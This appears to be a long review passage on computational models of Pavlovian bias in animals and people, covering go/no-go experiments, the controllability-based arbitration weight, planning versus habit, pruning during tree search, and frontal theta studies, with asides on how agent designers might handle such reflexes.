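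How strongly this supports the theory depends on the measure of bias, which was accuracy on the go square minus accuracy on the no-go square. Someone who presses on 90% of go trials and 40% of no-go trials scores 90 − 60 = 30 points. Doubling their average press rate of 65% and subtracting 100 also gives 30. This holds for any pair of rates, so the measure only reflects how much people pressed. In the full go/no-go task, a general tendency to press cancels out, but without losses it does not. Dorfman and Gershman point out that the high-control decoy rewarded pressing more, so a habit picked up from the decoy would have produced the opposite result. But people could still have pressed more because they were unsure what works, for example to explore, and the researchers agree that a version with punishments would be stronger evidence.

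The model comparison shares a weakness with the jellyfish experiment of Mahajan and colleagues. Neither model lets choice sharpness change with practice, so a participant who merely became more consistent would appear to have had a drop in ω.

The experiments also cannot separate the effect of control from the effect of surprise. A decoy that delivers a reward half the time is less predictable than one that delivers a reward on 80% of presses. The average absolute prediction error is 0.5 at the 50% rate and 0.32 at the 80% rate, so a weight based on associability would also be higher in the low-control condition.

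### Brain recordings from a task with losses

*Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh, 2021) reanalyzed two older data sets that used all four kinds of go/no-go trial, so participants could lose money as well as win it. One contained recordings of electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) from 34 people and the other contained brain scans from 30. The paper compared the updating model, which now started from ω = 0.5, with the fixed-ω version and a standard reinforcement learning model with a fixed bias. The updating model was favored in both data sets, but with a probability above 0.7 instead of above 0.99.

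The EEG analysis measured theta power, the strength of rhythms at 4 to 8 cycles per second, over the middle of the frontal cortex. Earlier studies had linked this signal to suppressing the bias. Theta power just after the picture appeared was lower on trials where the fitted ω was high (p < 0.05). Gershman and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of the arbitration, in which a belief in control triggers the effort to suppress the reflex. They found that neither prediction errors nor the expected accuracy of the choice explained the link. But the task did not manipulate control, and ω mostly fell during the session, so anything that raised theta with time or practice would produce the same pattern.

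The tendency to press grew with ω for rewards, as the theory requires, but stayed flat for threats, which the first experiments could not have shown. In the scan data, people at first pressed too much even when they faced a possible loss, and they held still too much only in the last 40 trials. The threat half of the bias therefore appeared late, when ω should have been at its lowest. Gershman and colleagues explain this by letting the Pavlovian value of a new cue start above zero, so that people treat every cue as promising until it leads to a loss. The fits gave such a starting value to 76% of people in one data set and 63% in the other. This is possible, but the standard model explains the same early pressing with a simple preference for action.

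In the scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, fell as inferred control rose. The researchers call this result surprising, and most earlier studies had found that activity there increased with control.

### Taking control away

A more direct test gives people control and then removes it. In *Intermittent absence of control during reinforcement learning interferes with Pavlovian bias*, Csifcsák, Melsæter and Mittner (2020) borrowed their method from research on learned helplessness, the passivity of animals that have received shocks they could not escape. They divided 46 adults into two groups, which both played a card game with all four kinds of go/no-go trial. Everyone played one block on the first day and nine blocks of 80 trials on the second, with new cards in each block. The correct choice brought the better outcome 70% of the time, and every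 press deducted one point. In three of the nine blocks, people in one group unknowingly received outcomes recorded earlier from a partner in the other group. They won and lost about as often as their partners, but their choices had no effect beyond the one-point deduction for pressing.

The bias shrank over the nine blocks in the group that always had control and barely changed in the other group. A direct comparison gave only weak evidence that the groups differed, since the data were about twice as likely if they did as if they did not. The difference was clearer in a fitted model, whose bias parameter fell more steeply in the group with control. In the other group, the parameter was slightly higher in the random blocks than in the rest, but this may be partly because the random blocks were the first, fourth and seventh and so came earlier on average.

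Over the nine blocks, the accuracy of the group with control rose from 59% to 69% on no-go cards that could win points, but fell from 71% to 47% on go cards that could win points. These participants had begun to hold back whenever they could win points, even when winning required a press. A falling ω can explain the improvement on the no-go cards, but not such a large drop on the go cards. Lowering ω weakens a bias towards pressing that helps on go cards, but the learned values still favour pressing, so accuracy should have stayed above 50%. The two groups earned about the same number of points.

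The same laboratory then ran a larger, preregistered study, *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making* (Csifcsák, Bjørkøy and colleagues, 2021). It tested 103 people in two blocks. Participants either had or lacked control in the first block, and received either a weak electric current through the scalp over the medial prefrontal cortex or sham stimulation. Among those who received sham stimulation, the planned measure of bias did not differ between high and low control. In an exploratory model, the bias again appeared to fall less after low control, with a probability of about 97% that the effect had this direction.

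In both studies, people without control did not report feeling less in control. Sedlinská, Bolte and colleagues (2023) made the loss of control more obvious in *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control*. They analysed data from 57 people over three blocks of 160 trials. In the first and third blocks, the correct choice led to the better outcome 80% of the time. In the second, the chance was 50% whatever people chose, which also meant fewer wins and more losses. Participants rated their control lowest in the second block. Yet in the group with sham stimulation, the bias parameter fell during that block and was lower still in the third.

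| Study (participants without real stimulation) | Bias under low control | Felt control | General tendency to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorfman and Gershman, 2019 | Higher | Not reported | Inseparable from the bias |
| Csifcsák and colleagues, 2020 | Fell less than with control; clear only in the model | No drop | Higher |
| Csifcsák and colleagues, 2021 | No difference on the planned measure; probably fell less in the model | No drop | Lower |
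| Sedlinská and colleagues, 2023 | Fell; no group kept control throughout | Dropped | Higher in the random block |

The first three studies agree on the direction of the effect if one accepts the models fitted in the 2020 and 2021 studies. The fourth contradicts them, but less sharply than it seems to. All its participants lost control in the second block, so it is unknown how far the bias would have fallen if they had kept control. The bias may have fallen less than it would have with practice alone. Still, the study does not support the prediction that the bias rises when control disappears.

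The last column is relevant to interpreting the 2019 experiments. In two of the three later studies, random feedback was associated with more pressing overall. In a task without losses, that increase would have looked exactly like a stronger Pavlovian bias.

Sedlinská and colleagues suggest that perceived control explains the conflict. In their account, people kept an illusion of control and relied on the bias when random outcomes still brought plenty of wins, but recognized that they lacked control when wins became rarer. This fits the ratings but contradicts Dorfman and Gershman's model, in which ω is the learner's belief that outcomes are uncontrollable. Under that model, people who notice the loss of control should show more bias than people who miss it. Reward frequency alone doesn't explain the conflict well either, because the low-control decoy in the 2019 study was also rewarded less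 often than the high-control one, yet the bias increased.

The stimulation results make the evidence even less clear. Both studies used the same electrode placement, and the researchers predicted that stimulation would reduce the bias each time. In 2021, people who received current while they lacked control showed somewhat less bias than people with control and sham stimulation, but the overall group difference was not significant. In 2023, current during the random block increased the bias, and the effect on the fitted parameter lasted into the third block. Theta power did not change significantly in 2023 and did not account for the change in bias.

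Making outcomes random removes control, but it also makes the outcomes harder to predict. Csifcsák and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that this was a flaw in their own method and in earlier ones, and they pointed to a newer design that varies control without changing predictability.

Even if the experiments had agreed, they would have been an awkward test of the equations, which never discount old evidence. Suppose an agent spends 100 trials with a cue where acting is rewarded 75% of the time and holding still 25%, and then 100 trials where either is rewarded half the time. If it tries both actions equally throughout and starts from the neutral estimates used earlier, ω falls almost to zero in the first half and is still only about 0.02 at the end of the second. Such an agent would keep treating its actions as effective long after a broken motor or a changed environment had made them useless.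 Shrinking L slightly towards its starting value on every trial would let the agent detect such changes sooner, but it would also bring back some bias where the agent really is in control.

### Pigeons that keep pecking

The main objection comes from negative automaintenance, the best-known example of a Pavlovian bias. Under an omission schedule the pigeon has complete control over its food, so a theory that ties the bias to lack of control should predict that the pecking stops, but it continues. Dorfman and Gershman say their model still has to explain this result.

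If an agent starts at ω = 0.62 with neutral estimates, then holds back five times and pecks five times, ω falls to about 0.02. This is because the Pavlovian predictor only predicts food on about half the trials, while the instrumental predictor soon learns which half. Yet most of the pigeons in the 1969 experiment kept pecking, some for more than 1,000 trials.

Capture cannot rescue the theory here, because the outcomes are certain and so even rare exceptions are very informative. An agent that has learned the rule and holds back on only 1% of trials still gains 0.056 nats of evidence per trial, or 56 nats in 1,000 trials. For ω to remain at one half after that, the agent's prior odds that food is uncontrollable would have to be e^56 to 1, or more than a trillion trillion to one.

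The theory has less to explain if Sanabria's pigeons, which pecked much less, are more typical than those of 1969. The bird that collected over 90% of its food behaved much as the model predicts. But people show a milder version of the same problem. In the 2020 card game, 80 trials of balanced practice at 70% against 30% should produce about 6.6 nats of evidence for control, enough to end the bias within the first block. Yet the group with control was still losing its bias over the nine blocks that followed. Restarting the arbiter with every new set of cards would bring the bias back at the start of each block, but it would not explain the decline from one block to the next. A partial reset might fit both facts, though nobody has tested one. In *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* (2026), too, people in the session without real stimulation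 learned which cues required a press but still pressed more for rewards than for threats. That result covers the whole session, so the bias may have faded by the end.

One repair would be to set a minimum value for ω, so that the reflex keeps some influence however good the evidence for control. The minimum would have to be high, because in the 2006 equation with β = 5, a constant weight of 0.2 reduces the food the agent collects by only about 5%. A builder whose aim is to collect the food has no reason to copy this minimum, since an agent without one would stop pecking within a few dozen trials.

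Some of the bias may also lie outside ω. Dorfman and Gershman cite work by Swart and colleagues, who found that people learn faster from a reward that follows a press than from one that follows holding still, and have more trouble learning from a punishment that follows holding still. These differences distort the learned action values, so the instrumental system itself favours pressing for rewards and holding still before threats. Even if the arbiter gave that system full control by lowering ω to zero, that part of the bias would remain.

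## Letting a planner overrule the bias

An arbiter that lowers ω shifts control to the instrumental system, which contains both a habitual controller and a goal-directed one, the planner. Dayan and colleagues simulated only the habitual controller in 2006, but they expected a planner to resist the bias better. A planner evaluates actions by searching a tree of possible futures, in which each branch links an action to its predicted outcome. For the pigeon on the omission schedule, one branch leads from pecking to no food and the other from holding back to food. Because the tree explicitly represents that pecking loses the food, the planner may be able to reject the reflex, whereas a habitual controller's stored values can only compete with it.

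This argument leaves out a step. The habitual agent in the 2006 simulation learned the correct values and still pecked. A planner would reach those values sooner, but if the designer put them into the same formula, the agent would settle at the same rate of pecking. Planning therefore protects an agent only if the planner can do more than supply values to that formula. For example, the program could predict the reward from following the reflex, compare it with the reward from the best alternative, and set ω to 0 whenever the shortfall is large enough. Dayan and colleagues gave no equation for this step.

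### Why practice could bring the bias back

Even an agent with such a veto is protected only while the planner is in charge. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a rule for deciding which controller that should be. Each controller estimates how reliable its own values are, and the agent favours the more reliable one. Early in training this is the planner, because it makes better use of a few experiences. If a rat knows that a corridor leads to a room and then finds food in the room, its planner can immediately infer that the corridor leads to food. The rat has to walk the corridor again, probably several times, before its habitual controller learns this, because that controller updates each stored value from the next one along, which is still inaccurate.

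With practice, the habitual controller's stored values become accurate, while a long search by the planner continues to add errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after n trials the planner's estimate has an error variance of 0.1/n + 0.02 and the habitual controller's has 0.5/n. The planner is more reliable after 5 trials (0.04 against 0.10), the two are equal after 20, and the habitual controller is much more reliable after 100 (0.005 against 0.021).

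If the planner can veto the reflex and the habitual controller cannot, misbehaviour should grow as control passes from the planner to the habitual controller. Dayan and colleagues suggest this happened in the Brelands' animals. The table uses the 2006 equations to give an idea of the size of the effect. The planner decides on some trials and holds back on 99% of them, and the habitual controller decides on the rest, with ω = 0.8 and β = 5. These figures are not in the paper.

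| Share of trials the planner decides | Pecking when habit decides | Pecking overall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% | 59% |
| 0% | 62% | 62% |

The middle column shows a side effect of the planner's success. The planner keeps v high by collecting the food, so the urge to peck is strongest on the few trials when the planner does not control the action.

Dayan and colleagues proposed lesion experiments that would shift the balance between the two controllers. Coutureau and Killcross had found in 2003 that switching off the infralimbic cortex, a region near the front of a rat's brain, brings back goal-directed behaviour in overtrained rats. If the proposal is right, the same treatment should reduce misbehaviour in an animal that has begun to drift. Damage to the neighbouring prelimbic cortex, which supports planning, should make the drift start sooner.

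The question seems to have stayed open for at least a decade. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) still listed interventions in both regions as possible future experiments on Pavlovian predictions. In *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan (2016) wrote that most data on responses to threats do not separate goal-directed from habitual control, although some evidence suggests that Pavlovian effects are stronger under habitual control.

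Dayan and Berridge also raise two points that would complicate such a test. First, a cue may gradually take on some of the qualities of the food it predicts, which might partly explain why a pig roots at a coin. Drift could then grow with training even if the same controller still determined behaviour. Second, experimenters usually test for a habit by making the food unwanted, for instance by pairing it with illness, and checking whether the animal still works for it. Dayan and Berridge suggest that an overtrained animal may still be predicting an outcome, but only a vague one, such as "tasty food" instead of watermelon. Making watermelon unwanted would then have little effect on its behaviour, and the experimenter would mistake its planning for habit.

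### When planning is worth its cost

An agent could avoid the handover to habit by planning every decision, but planning takes time and effort. Dayan and colleagues connect this effort with the will, which Ainslie, and Loewenstein and O'Donoghue after him, describe as the faculty that protects long-term preferences from short-term ones. Dayan and colleagues say that when effortful planning overrides the simpler controllers, the result amounts to "a sort of top-down quashing", which resembles what the other theories call will, so their account does not need a separate faculty.

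In *Deciding How To Decide*, Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw ask when that effort is worthwhile. They treat the choice of controller as a decision in itself, which they call a meta-decision. One of their examples is a person who is paid to keep a hand in icy water. Pulling the hand out is the default, and keeping it in takes continuous control. Control is worthwhile if it improves the outcome by more than the person could have gained by using the same time and attention for something else.

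Working out exactly whether planning is worthwhile would itself take planning, and deciding whether to do that planning would take still more, without end. Boureau and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on two rough measures instead. Controllability, here the difference in reward between the best action and a random one, estimates the benefit of planning. The average reward per unit of time estimates what the agent gives up by spending time on planning. An agent should therefore be more willing to plan when its choice of action matters more, and less willing when rewards are plentiful.

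Suppose that β is 5 for the pigeon agent, and that planning raises its food to 0.99 per trial but adds two seconds to each decision. With ω = 0.5, the agent gets 0.69 without planning, so planning adds 0.30. If the agent could get 0.1 per second elsewhere, it gives up 0.2 during the two seconds, and planning is worthwhile. If it could get 0.2 per second, it gives up 0.4 and does better to leave the reflex uncorrected. The break-even point is 0.15 per second. With ω = 0.2, the reflex reduces the agent's food so little that the break-even point falls to 0.02, and with ω = 0.8 it rises to about 0.3.

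Letting a bias persist may therefore be a reasonable way to save planning time. But time spent planning forgoes more reward in a rich environment, and if the cues there also predict larger rewards, they strengthen the Pavlovian bias too. An agent that followed this rule could override the bias least often where it is strongest.

Boureau and colleagues acknowledge that average reward is a short-sighted measure of what an agent gives up by planning, because it leaves out benefits that come later. This matters for the omission schedule, where working out once that pecking cancels the food could improve every later trial. They also say that the burden of mental effort is hard to measure in people. Without an independent measurement, one can make the account fit almost any persistent reflex by assuming that planning was too burdensome.

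The account extends to Pavlovian responses by analogy with habits, but the analogy is weak on the effect of practice. Practice makes a habit's stored values more accurate, so planning has less to add over time. Under an omission schedule, where responding cancels the reward, the Pavlovian response is as wrong after 1,000 trials as on the first, so overruling it remains just as valuable.

### Threats, and plans that barely help

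Rigoli and colleagues apply similar ideas to danger. In their model, a planner simulates each available action in turn, stores the expected values and chooses between them with a softmax rule. The Pavlovian controller predicts punishment from the cue alone and triggers one fixed response. The planner is more likely to determine what the agent does if the best action is much better than the worst, if the agent has had control in the past, or if the threat is still distant. The Pavlovian response becomes more likely as the agent expects more punishment.

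They simulated a rat that could press a lever, pull a chain or do nothing, which stood for freezing, when a cue warned of a shock. One simulation had two cues. At the first, pressing the lever always prevented the shock, and the planner kept or regained control. At the second, the best action was to pull the chain, which prevented only 20% of shocks. Freezing took over there even though it prevented none, through the same spiral as in the active avoidance calculation.

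Another simulation varied the agent's control over shocks while keeping the best possible result the same. At one cue, the agent avoided 20% of shocks whatever it did, and at the other it avoided 20% if it pulled the chain and none otherwise. The planner had more influence at the second cue, where the agent had control.

The model also carries a general belief about control from one situation to the next. One agent received shocks it could not influence for 500 trials, and another for 7,000. Both then moved to a new situation in which pulling the chain prevented 90% of shocks. The planner controlled the first agent, but the second froze, much like dogs in the classic experiments on learned helplessness. The time until the shock also mattered. At the cue with the worse prospects, the planner prevailed when the shock was 30 seconds away, but the reflex did when it was 3 seconds away.

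These are simulations, and the animal findings they reproduce are only partly relevant. Rigoli and colleagues point out that several of the experiments measured freezing without giving the animal a useful action for freezing to interfere with.

The rule also has the drawback of saving no computation, because the agent has to finish planning to find out how much better the best action is, and only then can it decide how far to trust the plan. Rigoli and colleagues assume that both controllers run in parallel, and leave open whether a meta-decision might choose between them first. Once an agent has calculated that pulling the chain prevents 20% of shocks and freezing prevents none, it has no reason to freeze. A builder could have the agent follow the plan whenever its advantage is reliable, however small, and keep the reflex for threats that arrive before the planner can finish.

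### Losses that stop the search

All these proposals assume that the reflex does not interfere with the planning itself. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found evidence that it does. Their 46 participants moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. On each trial, participants started from a random box and had to make between two and eight moves, aiming for the highest total. Eight moves allow 256 sequences. On half the trials, participants had to choose the whole sequence before moving.

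Each move won 140 or 20, lost 20, or brought a large loss, which was 70, 100 or 140 depending on the participant's group. Large wins often came right after large losses. When the large loss was 140, an equally good route always avoided it, so participants could ignore the moves that followed a large loss without earning less. Ignoring them cost money when the loss was 100, and cost the most when it was 70.

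A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of the choices. The fit improved when the search could stop at any step, and improved again when the model had a separate probability of stopping immediately after a large loss. Huys and colleagues use the term "pruning" for stopping after a large loss, and participants kept pruning even when it lost them money. The probability of stopping after a large loss was higher than the general stopping probability in 40 of the 46 participants, and it did not differ detectably between the groups.

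For example, a route that loses 70 and then wins 140 is worth 70 in total. Suppose the search breaks off after the loss with probability 0.6, about the level later studies estimated. The model then values the route at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, so an alternative worth 0 looks better. A planner cannot overrule this kind of reflex by examining what follows the loss, because the reflex has removed those outcomes from the tree.

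In a three-move problem, people in the group with the smallest loss accepted the loss immediately to reach the larger win that followed, but they tended to avoid the loss and miss the win when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. A fixed probability of pruning reproduced this pattern, although Huys and colleagues note that it would not do so for every arrangement of wins and losses.

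A second bias affected which moves participants chose. One box gave access to a large win, and participants correctly paid 20 to enter it 90% of the time when they had at least two moves left. With only one move left, they could no longer collect the win, but on about 40% of trials they still paid 20 to enter the box instead of gaining 20 by going elsewhere.

Huys and colleagues checked whether people pruned simply because they disliked losses more than they liked gains. Participants weighed the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but pruning still improved the model once it allowed for this. It is less certain that pruning is a reflex. The main argument for a reflex is that people did not prune less when pruning hurt their results more, but each group had only 15 or 16 people, and each person faced only one size of loss. With groups this small, the study could have missed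 a moderate adjustment. Pruning can also be a sensible way to save effort, since cutting a three-move tree at a large loss on the first move removes nearly half the work.

Later studies by overlapping teams found pruning again. The most recent, *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022), tested 30 unmedicated people with depression and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned to a similar degree. The 2012 study had linked pruning to mild depressive symptoms in healthy people, but in the 2022 study pruning was unrelated to the severity of depression among the depressed participants. The 2022 study used only the version of the task with a loss of 140, in which pruning does not reduce winnings. It therefore supports the claim that people prune, but does not test whether they keep pruning when it reduces their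 winnings.

The 2022 results also make it harder to estimate how much participants pruned. In the best-fitting model, participants weighed the large gain about three times as heavily as the large loss, the reverse of the 2012 pattern. More pruning makes routes through a loss less attractive, while less sensitivity to losses makes them more attractive, so a model can partly offset a change in one with a change in the other. Faulkner and colleagues say that their task does not separate pruning from a taste for risk very well. Including an attraction to boxes that had led to past wins improved the 2012 model, but it did not improve the 2022 model enough to justify including it.

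A planning program does not have to share this weakness. Some search methods skip only branches that are guaranteed to be worse than one already examined, so they never discard the best plan. However, they still require a lot of computation and need information that is rarely available outside games. A designer who saves time by stopping the search at every large loss would reproduce the human error.

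### Reflexes that draw on the same knowledge

Planning can also make a reflex stronger. In the 2006 pigeon model, the Pavlovian value v changes slowly because it is a running average of past rewards. Dayan and Berridge argue that animals can also compute Pavlovian values from a model of the world, citing as their main evidence a 2013 experiment by Robinson and Berridge. Rats learned that when one lever slid into the cage, they would get a squirt of water about three times as salty as seawater in the mouth. Another lever signalled sugar water. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

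On a later day, the experimenters gave the rats drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state the rats had never been in. They then presented the levers again without any salt or sugar. From the first presentations, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever more than ten times as much as before, and almost as eagerly as the sugar lever. They behaved as before towards the sugar lever and a third lever that signalled nothing. Pressing the salt lever had never produced salt, so the rats had not learned the approach as a useful action.

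A stored value would have stayed negative until the rats tasted salt in their new state. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the lever made the rats predict the taste of salt itself, which they valued according to their current need. The responses still came from the built-in list, but a change in the rats' bodies switched them from withdrawal to approach without any new experience of salt.

If an agent's planner and Pavlovian controller share one model, information that makes a goal more valuable would strengthen both the plan to reach it and the urge to approach its cue. Suppose the agent's model includes the facts that salt has just become worth 1 and that approaching the lever cancels its delivery. Under the 2006 formula with β = 5 and ω = 0.8, the agent would approach on 27% of first encounters if it used a stored cue value of 0, but on 95% if it recomputed that value as 1. To do better,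 the planner would have to be able to block the response.

The same mechanism can weaken a reflex when a reward loses its value or a danger disappears, which would be useful to someone building an agent. But Dayan and Berridge report that animals do not always update this way. After long training, a cue sometimes stays attractive even though the food it signals has become worthless.

It is also unclear how much planning the salt experiment involves. In an earlier study, rats still revalued what they had learned about salt after surgeons had removed the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that most accounts link with planning. The cue may evoke some of the outcome's sensory qualities without a search through possible futures. Dayan and Berridge said nobody had yet written a full algorithm for the process. A simple link from cue to outcome would be easy to build, and it would let a reflex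 respond at once to changes in what the agent needs. But it would not predict that approaching the cue cancels the outcome, because that depends on the action as well as the cue.

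## Suppressing the bias at the moment of choice and training it down

A planner that can veto a reflex has to search to determine when to do so. An agent can use less computation by skipping the search, checking only whether the built-in response and the learned one disagree, and weakening the reflex on the trials where they do. A slower method is to practise on those trials until the bias shrinks. Researchers have tested both methods mainly in people.

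### Damping the reflex when it disagrees

The first method needs a conflict signal, c. It is 1 on trials where the action with the highest learned value differs from the built-in response, and 0 on all others. The signal then lowers the Pavlovian weight ω. None of the studies below uses exactly this equation, but it shows the idea in its simplest form:

ω(t) = ω₀(1 − k·c(t))

Here ω₀ is the weight when there is no conflict, and k, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that weight the signal removes. With ω₀ = 0.8 and k = 0.75, the weight drops to 0.2 on conflict trials. In the omission schedule, the pigeon agent detects the conflict after the first time it holds back and eats. From then on it behaves like an agent with ω = 0.2, so at β = 5 it loses about 5% of its food instead of 62%. Setting k to 1 would remove the reflex from conflict trials, like the planner's veto.

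A designer could get the same result in this task by fixing ω at 0.2. The conflict signal matters when the agent has no learned preference yet, for example when it meets something that resembles a known danger. The reflex then keeps its full strength, which is useful if a wrong first try would be harmful.

The weakness of the rule is that c depends on what the agent has learned so far, which may be wrong. Suppose holding still is the correct response to a threatening cue but leads to punishment on 20% of trials anyway. The agent holds still on the first trial and happens to be punished. With a learning rate of 0.2, holding still is now worth −0.2 and acting is worth 0, so the agent detects a conflict and suppresses a reflex that was right. Under the sign-reversed 2006 formula with β = 5, its chance of acting on the next trial is 65%, compared with 35% if ω had stayed at 0.8. The agent could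 wait for more evidence before relying on its learned values, but then it would be slower to suppress a harmful reflex.

The same problem affects how to interpret the experiments. In a go/no-go task, the researcher knows from the start which cues involve a conflict, but participants must learn something about the correct response to a cue before they can suppress the bias selectively.

### Theta rhythms and the brake

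The main evidence that people have such a mechanism comes from midfrontal theta power, the EEG measure that Gershman and colleagues read as a sign of inferred control. Cavanagh, Eisenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Frontal Theta Overrides Pavlovian Learning Biases*, recorded it during the go/no-go task. Stronger theta went with a better ability to overcome the bias, both across people and across trials within one person. They also used the theta signal as an input to a learning model, so that the strength of the bias could vary with it.

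Gershman and colleagues reanalysed these recordings with a model that predicted theta instead of taking it as an input. They found a modest link: theta differed between trials with a high and a low fitted ω by about 0.37 standard deviations, calculated from the reported t-value of 2.09 in a comparison of 32 people.

When a task has only one button, a reflex is hard to tell apart from a learned preference, since both can make a person press more. Swart and colleagues therefore gave 34 people more than one button (*Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases in motivated action*, 2018). A Pavlovian urge to act favours every button equally, whereas learning favours the correct one. Theta rose with the level of conflict and accompanied a weaker Pavlovian bias. Activity over motor and lateral prefrontal regions also synchronized with activity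 over the midfrontal cortex, as would be expected if the midfrontal cortex detected conflict and signalled the areas that prepare movement.

Swart and colleagues also tested whether theta was linked to the bias in learning. In their model, the learning rate is ε₀ + κ for a reward that follows a press and ε₀ − κ for a punishment that follows holding still, where ε₀ is the ordinary rate. Theta after the cue was not linked to this bias. Between about 150 and 476 milliseconds after the feedback, theta was stronger for worse outcomes, but it did not change significantly in the cases where people's learning was biased.

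Suppressing the bias only at the moment of choice may therefore leave the learned values distorted. For example, suppose ε₀ is 0.2, κ is 0.1, and a cue leads to a loss of 1 on 80% of trials if the agent holds still and on 20% if it presses. The value of holding still should settle at −0.8, but it settles at about −0.67 because the agent learns half as fast from each punishment for holding still. Pressing then has an advantage of 0.47 instead of 0.6, even if ω is 0.

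These correlations do not show that theta weakens the bias. Theta could reflect a conflict that some other process resolves. Alertness, or better knowledge of the cue, could also raise theta and improve the choice. Using theta as an input to a model does not rule out these explanations, since anything that varies with theta could improve the fit in the same way. Michael Frank, one of the researchers on the 2013 study, told Brown University (2013) that his laboratory was starting to manipulate theta directly to test its causal role.

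Brain stimulation experiments have since produced conflicting results. *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning* (Vahedi, Mundorf and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a weak current over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the side of the forehead, reduced the bias. In the experiment by Sedlinská and colleagues, current over the medial prefrontal cortex increased the bias while participants lacked control. The first result supports a causal role for the prefrontal cortex, but neither experiment isolates theta as the cause.

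### More at stake, the same bias

If people can suppress the bias, they should suppress it more when the choice matters more, by the same reasoning that Boureau and colleagues applied to planning. The opposite prediction is also reasonable, because a larger predicted reward should strengthen the urge to approach it.

In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases in humans*, Algermissen and den Ouden (2024) tested the two predictions against each other in a preregistered study of 55 people and analysed data from 54. Participants learned which pictures of gems to press for. On half the trials, a red circle around the gem meant they could win or lose 50 points instead of 10. The correct response led to the better outcome 80% of the time.

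The size of the stakes had no detectable effect on whether people pressed. Trials where the bias agreed with the correct response had an advantage of 0.600 on the log-odds scale, and high stakes changed that advantage by an estimated −0.007. Separate tests of the four kinds of trial also showed no effect, and none emerged over the session.

High stakes slowed people down, and slightly more on the conflict trials. That extra slowing was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it was not significant when the researchers included the one participant they had excluded for performing no better than chance. The general slowing was clear, though, and it is a strange result if people were using the extra time to choose better.

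Fitted models suggest that participants were not being more careful. In a drift-diffusion model, a more careful person waits for more evidence before responding, which makes responses slower and more accurate. Algermissen and den Ouden found that a longer "non-decision time", the time spent seeing the cue and moving the finger, described their data better. However, the average change in non-decision time was close to zero and not significant, so the model's better fit may reflect differences between people more than a shared effect.

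They suggest that high stakes may trigger control that does nothing useful, or that a large imminent reward may interrupt whatever the person is doing, as it does in rodents. They also consider whether high stakes strengthen the reflex and the suppression equally, so that the two cancel. This remains possible, but they point out that people who could detect the conflict and add control on the right trials had no obvious reason to stop before the bias was gone.

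The result is also hard to reconcile with the 2006 formula. Making values five times as large acts like making β five times as large, which should change accuracy on most kinds of trial. Accuracy stayed the same, so perhaps people had learned whether a gem was good or bad and didn't use the number of points when they chose. For a designer, this suggests that labelling a decision as important may make the agent slower without making it less biased, unless the program connects the label to ω.

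### A busy memory

Suppressing the bias might also require working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind. In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load when Pavlovian motivational control affects instrumental learning*, Park, Doh and colleagues (2023) expected the bias to grow if they kept working memory busy. The 49 people in the analysis did the ordinary go/no-go task and a harder version in which they also had to judge, after every choice, whether the current picture matched the one from two trials before.

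| | Ordinary task | With memory load |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 92% | 82% |
| Hold still to win | 69% | 57% |
| Press to avoid losing | 76% | 72% |
| Hold still to avoid losing | 85% | 79% |
| Bias (difference between the averages) | 16 points | 16 points |

The load reduced accuracy on all four kinds of trial but did not change the measured bias. This result alone would not show that the underlying bias was unchanged, because more random choices shrink the differences between conditions and could mask a stronger bias. Park and colleagues also fitted models that estimate random choice and bias separately. In these models, the load slowed learning and made choices more random but did not change the bias.

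The load could still have had two opposite effects on the bias, by slowing the learning of what each picture predicts and by weakening the suppression. The bias peaked later under load, but after the peak it was about the same size in both tasks, which counts against a hidden loss of suppression. It seems that either whatever limits the bias in people does not depend much on working memory, or people were suppressing very little of it even without the load.

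### Faces that help and faces that hinder

Vahedi and colleagues replaced the abstract pictures usually used as cues with photographs of faces. They recruited 137 people and analysed data from 121 of them. In one group the expression matched the correct response, with happy faces for pressing and angry faces for holding still. In a second group this pairing was reversed, and in a third all faces were neutral.

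The bias was about 28 percentage points with neutral faces, 13 with matching faces and 12 with mismatching ones. (These figures are half the paper's coefficients because the paper adds the two differences instead of averaging them.) Judged only by the size of the bias, both kinds of emotional face seem to help equally.

Matching faces improved accuracy by about 19 points on the trials that required holding still to win. Mismatching faces lowered accuracy on the easy trials, by about 11 points when people had to press to win and 12 when they had to hold still to avoid a loss, and did not significantly improve accuracy on the conflict trials. An agent's measured bias can therefore fall because the agent fails more often on trials where the bias used to help.

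Even the success of the matching faces can be explained simply, because both happy faces required a press and both angry faces required holding still. Someone who noticed this could choose the correct action from the expression alone and ignore what the faces predicted. The mismatching faces followed an equally reliable rule, but it went against the response that faces naturally invite, and people did worse. The study shows that a second reflex can counteract the first if the designer already knows which action is correct.

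Half the blocks gave feedback after each choice. The bias was larger in the blocks without feedback, at about 21 points compared with 15. It also grew slightly over the eight blocks, even though the same four faces appeared throughout.

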